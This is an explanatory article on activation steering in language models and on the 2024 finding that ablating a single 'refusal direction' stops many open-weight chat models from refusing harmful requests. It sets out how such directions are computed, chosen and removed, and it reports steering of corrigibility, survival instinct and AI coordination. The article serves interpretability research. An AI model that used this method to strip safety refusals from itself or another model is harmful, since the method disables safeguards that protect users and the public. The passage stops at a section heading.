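# Refusal Directions and Activation Steering as a Widely Copied Result in AI Interpretability

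## What are activations, directions and exemplars?

Activation steering is a family of methods that control a language model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The methods belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that adding a single vector to the activations could change the sentiment or topic of a model's output without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues then reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one direction stopped 13 chat models from refusing most harmful requests. Many other groups copied these experiments. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientific fields form around concrete solved problems that their members learn from and imitate.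 He called these problems exemplars.

### How a chat model processes a request

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the list. If x is a token's list at the start of a layer, the layer first computes x̃ = x + Attn(x), where the attention term also depends on the earlier tokens, and then passes on x̃ + MLP(x̃). After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

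*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and as the channel through which layers communicate. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the value of the stream for one token at one layer, so a 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 640 activations, counting one per token at the start of each layer.

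Two properties of the residual stream matter for steering. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a change made at a middle layer can affect every later layer. The individual coordinates also have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would produce a model that behaves identically. This is a reason to look for meaning in directions rather than in single coordinates.

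A chat model, like any other language model, continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates*. A chat template turns the conversation into that sequence, usually with control tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends. Formats differ between models, even those built on the same base. Many templates end with tokens that mark the start of a reply, and without them a model may continue the user's message.

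Arditi and colleagues measure activations at the template tokens that come after the user's instruction. By then the model has processed the whole request, and since these tokens are the same for every prompt, any difference between activations there must come from the text before them.

Developers train models to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as fine-tuning the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. This seems to require few refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training examples was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

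Training of this kind gives a model two options, full compliance or a stock apology. Its choice can depend heavily on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered a dry technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a request for the same information that began with "Tell me how". Models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trace this to the training data, where harmful queries also contain harmless phrasing and the model learns to refuse in response to both. OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, rewarding answers that are as helpful as safety rules allow, so the sharp choice between complying and refusing is more typical of the models researchers studied in 2024 than of chat models in general.

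Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send text to a company's server and read the reply cannot run these experiments. Open-weight models provide this access because anyone can download, inspect and change their parameters, or weights. Arditi and colleagues used open-weight models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families.

### The linear representation hypothesis

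A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in activation space. The component of an activation along a direction is their dot product, a number that measures how strongly the direction is present. Calling something a "refusal direction" assumes that a concept or behaviour can correspond to a direction.

The linear representation hypothesis goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the modern version to a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*. The survey defines it as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It found 2 new papers using the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and a large share of the papers it classified assumed the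 hypothesis to justify a method.

The idea that networks represent features linearly is still a hypothesis. The strong version, that all features are linear, looks false because several studies have found exceptions. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear, has plenty of supporting cases, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some". They want researchers to make narrower claims, each tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

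A model trained on moves in the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations, could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers used the labels "my" pieces and "your" pieces instead. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their color.

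Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. The first is that a linear method can read a concept from the activations, and the second is that the model uses that information to produce its output. A probe can support the first claim without showing the second. To test the second, researchers have to intervene on the activations and see whether behaviour changes, as they do in steering.

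A model seems to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) treats as the companion of the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent the extra features as overlapping directions. If so, changing one feature will usually affect others slightly.

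### How to find, add and remove a direction

The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at one layer and one token position to get μ. They do the same with harmless prompts to get ν. The vector they want is

r = μ − ν

and dividing r by its own length gives the unit vector r̂. Every combination of layer and token position yields a different r, so someone has to choose among the candidates.

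Activation addition pushes activations along the vector:

x′ = x + αr

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes activations in the opposite direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes such a steering vector as a learned bias because it shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the prompt. Arditi and colleagues use α = 1 and add r to every token's activation at a single layer.

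Directional ablation removes the component along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is the dot product of the activation x with r̂, and it measures how much of the activation lies along r̂. Ablation subtracts exactly that much, so the amount varies from one activation to the next. Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token so that no later layer can write the direction back into the residual stream. The length of r does not affect ablation, but it sets the size of the change when r is added to an activation.

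For example, if activations had two dimensions and averaged (5, 6) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones, then r would be (3, 4). Its length would be √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ would be (0.6, 0.8).

If a new harmful prompt has activation (6, 7), its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2. Ablation subtracts 9.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.52, 7.36) and leaves (0.48, −0.36), whose component along r̂ is zero. If a harmless prompt has activation (1, 3), adding r moves it to (4, 7) and raises its component along r̂ from 3 to 8, slightly above the harmful average of 7.8.

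Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. It sends the harmful average, (5, 6), and the harmless average, (2, 2), to the same point, (0.32, −0.24), which removes the average difference between the groups. An ablated harmful prompt still doesn't match a typical harmless one, because the harmless average has a component of 2.8 along r̂ before ablation.

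Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Whatever the vectors' lengths, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vector (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 1 with (6, 8), 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (4, −3). Braun uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the steering directions given by individual training examples match.

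In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in two dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of a random pair is typically within a few hundredths of zero. A value of 0.3 would therefore be evidence that the two vectors are related, while a value near zero may be due to chance.

Cosine similarity also measures how much ablating one direction affects features that overlap with it. Suppose the toy model stores an unrelated feature along (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with r̂. Ablating r̂ turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter and points in a different direction.

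### Kuhn's terms

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how sciences develop. Most of the time, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, research that builds on past achievements their community accepts, for the time being, as its foundation. They solve puzzles, expecting each to have a solution and knowing roughly what it would look like. Kuhn called the founding achievements paradigms. A paradigm is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and it leaves them plenty of problems to work on.

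Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, found that Kuhn's book used the word "paradigm" in at least twenty-two different ways. In a postscript dated 1969, Kuhn reduced these to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that a scientific community shares, including its theories, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is one of those shared things, a concrete solved problem that serves as a model for solving others. Kuhn called this an exemplar. Students meet exemplars in laboratories and at the ends of textbook chapters, and working scientists meet more of them in journals.

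The inclined plane is an exemplar from physics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on another, however steep, and he learned to see a pendulum as the same sort of case. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a solid swinging body by imagining it as many small Galilean pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by treating the water like Huygens' pendulum. A single law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent", covers all these problems, but Kuhn thought the statement alone would be nearly useless to someone who had never worked through the cases. Huygens and Bernoulli learned from the earlier solutions to see a new problem as like an old one.

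According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles for later research and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions.

An anomaly is a finding that violates the expectations a paradigm has created. On Kuhn's account, scientists resolve most anomalies by ordinary means and set others aside without dropping the paradigm. A crisis comes only when especially troublesome anomalies pile up and scientists lose confidence in the shared approach.

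A preparadigmatic field has not yet reached normal science. Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton, when rival schools each favoured the phenomena their own theory explained best and every author felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. In his later postscript, Kuhn allows that such schools have paradigms too, and that a maturing field acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that reliably supplies puzzles skilled people can solve. On this revised view, one much-imitated example is not enough to show that a field has matured.

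A field without exemplars gives newcomers no agreed model of good work to learn from, so people ask whether there are any in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended. They debate this most in interpretability, which many people call preparadigmatic, though the researcher Lee Sharkey rejects that label in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*.

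## How does activation steering work, and how reliable is it?

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether adding a vector to a model's activations could make it write a chosen sentence without changing its weights. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. For each sentence, they started with a random vector, added it to the activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent (a step-by-step numerical search) to make the sentence as probable as possible.

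This worked almost perfectly in the middle of the network. Adding the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12 gave output that scored 99 to 100 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely two texts match. The score fell to 34 when the vector was added at the embedding and to 7 when it was added just before the output. Later researchers also found that steering works best at early or middle layers.

A vector that reproduces one sentence isn't much use for controlling behaviour, but the same paper includes an experiment closer to later steering methods. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews and those of 100 negative ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. At a multiplier of 1, "the desserts were very bland" didn't change, and at 1.5, "bland" became "tasty". Higher multipliers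 often made the model repeat itself. The calculation was already a difference in means, though each vector in the averages had to be found by a separate search.

### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, removed the search. Their method, ActAdd, computes a steering vector from two short prompts:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
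2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token.
4. Multiply the result by a number that sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled result to the activations of the first tokens at the same layer, and let the run continue.

The method needs no labelled data and no training. Step 5 changes only the opening tokens, so it affects the rest of the text only through attention. The user chooses the layer and strength by trying different combinations.

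Turner and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The model normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Examples like this one are weak evidence because the researchers chose the most compelling of three outputs for each, and dropped one of twelve demonstrations because its outputs were unimpressive. They also list failures. The "Love" vector without "Hate" subtracted did not remove the insults, a wedding vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences, and a vector meant to teach the model a rule about the word "goose" produced nonsense.

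Most of the measured tests use a vector made from "weddings" minus a blank space. In one test, Turner and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. Lower perplexity means the model predicts a text better. Steering cut perplexity on wedding-related sentences by 12.5% and left it almost unchanged on the others. In another test, they generated 200 continuations of a neutral prompt for each layer. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector had a negligible effect on the model's answers to nearly 30,000 general-knowledge prompts.

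They also tested whether steering has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. Placing "weddings" in front of each sentence helped the model predict wedding-related text about as much as steering did, but it raised perplexity on unrelated text by 13%. In a second test, they took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This barely made the text angrier, whereas the usual vector, taken from layer 20, had a strong effect. Much of the vector's effect therefore comes from the processing in the earlier layers.

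The first version of the paper, *Activation Addition*, reported results for GPT-2-XL and replications on Llama-13B and GPT-J-6B. A later version added tests on LLaMA-3 and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered OPT's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, and LLaMA-3's from 0.114 to 0.108. In a second test, the models had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised OPT's success rate from 44.5% to 56.4% on negative reviews and from 17.5% to 43.2% on positive ones, but it also more than doubled the text's disfluency score in both directions.

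Turner and colleagues describe their result on negative reviews as the best to date. That is true of steered LLaMA-3, which reached 66.9%. On OPT, an older method called PREADD-S did better than steering (62.4%), though with much less fluent text. The fluency comparison is uncertain because Turner and colleagues restricted their models to the most likely tokens, while the published figures for other methods came from unrestricted sampling. These tests show that a vector made from two words can shift sentiment in a model several times the size of GPT-2-XL, but not that steering was the best method available.

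### Three variants

Li, Patel and colleagues independently developed a similar method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), with the narrower aim of making models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. A probe on LLaMA-7B's activations told true answers from false ones more accurately than the model answered the questions, with a gap of about 40%, which suggested that the model contained information it wasn't using.

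Their method acts on the attention part of each layer, which has several "heads" working in parallel. They trained a probe on every head, kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted each head's output towards its average for true answers. They scored the results by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, since a model can be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The score rose from 30.5% to 43.5% for LLaMA-7B. For Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, in a test that used more of the questions to find the directions. When the shift was made too strong, the score fell again as the model increasingly declined to comment.

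Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the direction:

| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The direction the probe uses to classify answers | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The probe's direction was trained to tell true answers from false ones, but steering with it worked much less well than steering with a simple difference in means. A direction that works well for reading a concept from the activations can therefore work less well for changing what the model does with that concept.

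Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named this kind of work and widened its scope, applying it to safety problems such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Their "top-down" approach starts from high-level concepts and activity across many neurons, instead of breaking the network into individual units. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the approach into two steps. Representation reading finds where a concept shows up in the activations, and representation control changes the activations to steer the output.

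Methods for computing the direction also differ. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes the usual one. Researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, subtract the activations within each pair, and apply principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. They can then use that direction to detect the concept or to steer with it.

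Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the variant that later reliability studies tested most closely. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited under the name Rimsky) introduced it. CAA differs from ActAdd in three ways. It uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, which averages out the peculiarities of any single pair. The two prompts in each pair are identical except for the final token. CAA also adds the vector to every token after the user's prompt instead of to the first few tokens.

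Each prompt is a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in. For instance, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The question appears in two prompts, one ending with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at those two letters across all such pairs. Computing it takes less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

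Panickssery and colleagues applied CAA to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which, unlike GPT-2-XL, had been trained for chat and safety. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), corrigibility (accepting changes to one's own goals) and refusal. On held-out multiple-choice questions, adding the corrigibility vector raised the 13-billion model's average probability for the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For refusal, adding the vector raised the probability from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

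The results were different for the 7-billion model's free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated on a ten-point scale for how much of each behaviour they showed. Adding the vector raised corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, but refusal scored 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added, and 4.60 with it subtracted. The paper says that steering changed GPT-4's ratings for all seven behaviours, but its refusal figures contradict this, at least at that strength. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference between free-form and multiple-choice results, because the paper reports that steering also changed the smaller model's multiple-choice answers.

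A more likely explanation is that the vector came from the wrong place. It captures the difference between having picked a refusing option and having picked a complying one from a printed list, which may not be what makes a model open its reply with an apology. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the tokens just before the reply, and it had a large effect on what the model wrote.

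Most of the evidence on the reliability of steering comes from multiple-choice tests. A vector can change the probabilities of "A" and "B" without changing what a model writes, so these tests may not show whether steering works on open-ended text.

### Is steering better than prompting?

Anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it to behave differently, so prompting is the natural baseline for steering. The early papers reach different conclusions about how the two compare, partly because some of them used weak prompts.

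The prompting baseline for OPT was one of these. It was meant to lower toxicity but raised it from 0.134 to 0.200. Toxicity was much lower both with steering and with no intervention at all.

Li and colleagues compared steering with a stronger baseline, few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples of truthful answers. LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% on their combined measure with few-shot prompting and 43.5% with steering, when both methods used a similar share of the benchmark's questions. Steering alone did worse than prompting alone, but combining them raised the score to 51.4%.

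Panickssery and colleagues compared CAA with system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the conversation begins. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour when they tried to increase that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
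| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for quick rewards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

When the aim was to increase a behaviour, steering did better than the prompt on four behaviours and worse on three, including refusal. Combining steering with the prompt gave the highest score on five. When the aim was to reduce a behaviour, steering did better on five of the seven. Subtracting the vector lowered the refusal score to 0.56, compared with 0.74 for a prompt discouraging refusal. The researchers acknowledge that more careful prompts might have done better.

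A practical advantage of steering is that users can adjust its strength by changing a number, without rewriting anything. It can also have side effects. On a general-knowledge test that Panickssery and colleagues converted to two-option questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. This fell to 0.59 with the refusal vector added and to 0.57 with the hallucination vector subtracted. The researchers considered the effect on performance insignificant.

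Turner and colleagues speculated that steering might bring out abilities that no prompt can. In recent experiments, Akar took a vector that made small open-weight models answer in German and searched for a string of tokens that would produce the same activations when appended to the user's prompt. The strings reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly, but the match was weaker for a vector that suppressed refusal. So for some behaviours, an input can do what the steering vector does, although finding it took an automated search with access to the model's internals.

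### Inputs that move the wrong way

The results so far are averages, and an average can rise while results on many individual inputs get worse. CAA is likely to have uneven effects because, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, a fixed vector doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. The chosen strength therefore doesn't fully determine how much of the behaviour the model ends up showing.

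In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues examined CAA one input at a time. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each covering a different behaviour or personality trait. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For each question, the researchers subtracted the logit of the answer that doesn't show the behaviour from the logit of the answer that does. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the differences, and called its slope "steerability".

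Suppose the logit difference for a question is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at strength 1. The slope is 1.5, so steering works as intended. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and Tan and colleagues call the input anti-steerable.

Every behaviour tested produced a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes, meaning they were anti-steerable. These were mostly datasets with low typical steerability, where the slopes often fell into two clusters, sometimes one on each side of zero.

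If a vector moves almost half the inputs the wrong way, it gives essentially no control over the direction of change, which is different from reliably doing the opposite of what researchers want. A vector unrelated to the target behaviour that nudged the logits at random would also move about half the inputs the wrong way. The measure also counts every negative slope, however slight, and many of these would leave the model's answer unchanged.

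Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Steering worked much better when the target answer was labelled "B" in some datasets, and "A" in others. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, it also mattered whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors, so an imbalance in the labels can't be the cause. These irrelevant features explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

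They also computed vectors with one prompt and applied them with another, such as one with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting tended to keep working, though less well on average, and the drop was larger for Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a practical limitation, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

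Mostly the same datasets were steerable in both models, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Whether steering works therefore seems to depend mainly on the behaviour, or on how a dataset represents it, and less on the particular model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would help. They took 36 datasets of the same kind and computed vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. Each type used a filled-in answer letter (as in CAA), an instruction, five worked examples, or some combination of the three. They computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

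Vectors from all seven prompt types moved the model in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way. Across individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. Vectors for the same behaviour often differed greatly between prompt types, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, not far above chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Even so, they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

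### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the activations that go with reliable steering. Both can be measured before anyone steers the model.

The first is how closely the individual difference vectors agree. Each pair of prompts gives one difference vector, and the steering vector is their average. If one pair gives (3, 4) and another gives (4, 3), the average is (3.5, 3.5), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with both. If the second pair gives (4, −3) instead, the average is (3.5, 0.5), and its similarity with each falls to 0.71. When hundreds of pairs point in scattered directions, the average may be similar to hardly any of them. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences pointed in much the same direction as the steering vector, while in the least steerable ones they were widely scattered and some were perpendicular to it.

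The second property is how well the two kinds of example separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measured each activation's position on the line through the two averages and calculated a discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the two groups, which measure their spread. If the averages are at 1 and −1, the groups hardly overlap when both standard deviations are 0.5 (d′ = 4) but overlap heavily when both are 2 (d′ = 1). Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

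Both findings fit the idea that steering works when the model represents a behaviour along one consistent direction. But they are correlations across 36 multiple-choice datasets in one model from 2023, and the researchers call for tests on other models and on questions that aren't multiple choice.

Braun's longer thesis on the same question, published online in 2026, extends the analysis but uses the same model and datasets, so it isn't an independent check. In the six most steerable datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs, depending on the prompt type, compared with about half of inputs in the six least steerable.

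The thesis also tests whether researchers need more data and finds that they mostly don't. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The vectors for steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs, as one would expect if their activation differences point in similar directions. For less steerable behaviours, more pairs give a more precise estimate of an average that doesn't steer well.

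Braun then checked whether the result on separation depends on the direction used to measure it. He trained two standard classifiers to find the directions that best separate the two groups, and again found better separation in the more steerable datasets. The classifiers also separated the groups almost completely in datasets where the groups overlap along the steering direction. This separation is weak evidence about how the model represents the behaviour, because he measured it on the same 1,000 activations he used to train the classifiers. With so few points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even arbitrary ones.

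Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may be hard to steer because the datasets are too small or of poor quality, because the model doesn't represent the behaviour linearly, or because the model represents what people consider one behaviour as several. Braun favours the second explanation and argues that a single added vector is too simple to match a nonlinear representation. His tests of sample size and prompt type are evidence against the training data being at fault, but they don't distinguish the second explanation from the third. A mixture of several behaviours, each with its own direction, would also produce scattered differences and overlapping groups.

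His comparison of prompt types also suggests that rewriting prompts to increase agreement doesn't make a hard-to-steer behaviour easier to control. Adding instructions to the prompts made the individual differences agree much more closely, and with some of these prompts, ten pairs were enough to give a nearly stable vector for most datasets. But these vectors didn't work better, possibly because the same instruction appears in every pair, so the differences may reflect the instruction more than the behaviour. Agreement can still help researchers decide which behaviours are worth trying to steer.

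## What did the 2024 refusal-direction study do and find?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues changed how often chat models refuse in their own words, which Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector had failed to do. Their study grew out of two mentoring programmes for new AI safety researchers and a stalled attempt to explain refusal in finer detail.

### From six attention heads to one direction

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso started the work in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) in Berkeley, where Nina Panickssery mentored them. Arditi published the first results in December 2023 as a forum post, *Refusal mechanisms*. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 32 requests that all began "Tell me how to make a". Half ended with a harmful object, such as a bomb, and half with a harmless one, such as a pie. As a quick measure of refusal, the researchers subtracted the model's next-token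 logit for "Sure" from its logit for "Sorry".

The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request and saved its activations, then ran it on a harmless one, such as how to make a pie, and swapped in some of the saved values. If the model then refused, the swapped activations were enough to cause refusal.

Swapping activations worked in three places. Two were unsurprising, because swapping early activations at the object's own token in effect turns "pie" into "bomb", and swapping late activations at the last token overwrites the answer directly. The third was a template token after the request, at layers 5 to 15. With a patch there at layer 9, the model declined to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The patch had made the model treat the request as harmful, although it still treated the request as being about a pie.

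The researchers traced most of this effect to six attention heads. Patching only those heads produced a cheerful reply with a warning about pies that contain illegal ingredients, and doubling the heads' contribution produced an outright refusal. For each head, they computed the difference between its average outputs on harmful and harmless requests. The six differences pointed in similar directions, so the researchers averaged them into a single "refusal direction". Adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse to give a smoothie recipe, and subtracting it could suppress a refusal.

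The heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. In a comment under the post, the researchers reported trying to stop refusals by replacing the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt and, separately, by ablating the heads. The model refused as strongly as before, so other parts of the model must also be able to trigger refusal. Subtracting the direction had stopped refusals, however, perhaps because those other parts write to the residual stream along a similar direction.

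The project continued in the winter of 2023–24 at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new researchers with mentors for 12 weeks. Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised it. The group first looked for a complete "refusal circuit", the heads and neurons that produce refusals and the connections between them. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of the paper they posted on a forum in April 2024.

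They looked for a feature instead. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request activate one intermediate feature, which then puts the model into a refusing mode. If refusal depends on this feature, erasing it should stop refusals of every kind, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

The second of these effects wasn't new. Zou and colleagues had already raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points in the model Vicuna 13B by adding a harmfulness direction, and the preview calls its own result from adding the direction unsurprising. Other groups had shown that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training. The team added a section on this earlier work a day after posting the preview, after commenters discussed what was original. The team could claim two findings as new, that removing one direction stops refusals in free-form answers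 and that this holds across many models.

The full paper followed in June 2024, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, published it in its 2024 proceedings.

### Choosing one vector

Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four public collections of requests that models should refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They used 128 of each kind to compute candidate vectors and another 32 of each to choose among them. They filtered both sets to exclude prompts that appeared in the final tests.

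The 13 chat models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Main method of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning on example answers |
| Yi | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning on example answers |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | Optimisation for preferred answers |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Optimisation for preferred answers |
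| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | Optimisation for preferred answers |

The mix of training methods matters because a result found only in models trained one way might be a by-product of that method.

For each model, they computed a difference in means at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. Generating and grading full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a shortcut based on the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways, and in Llama 2 the typical first token is "I", as in "I cannot". If P is the total probability the model gives to such tokens, the refusal metric is

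log(P / (1 − P))

This is zero when P is 0.5, about 2.2 when P is 0.9 and about −2.2 when P is 0.1.

Each candidate then received three scores on the validation prompts:

- the average refusal metric on harmful prompts with the direction ablated, which should be low;
- the average refusal metric on harmless prompts with the vector added, which should be high;
- the change that ablation causes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

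Among the candidates that scored above zero on the second measure and below 0.1 on the third, they chose the one with the lowest score on the first. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output might only control whether the model says "I", and ablating it would lower the refusal metric without changing whether the model refuses. The search took about an hour for the largest models. It selected layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, consistent with the earlier finding that steering works best at early or middle layers.

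For the April preview, the group selected a direction only by how well it stopped refusals. The paper's rules also required the direction to raise the refusal metric on 32 harmless validation prompts, which makes the paper's second test less independent. But the final tests used new prompts and full replies, so a direction that worked only on the validation prompts would have failed them.

### Removing and adding the direction

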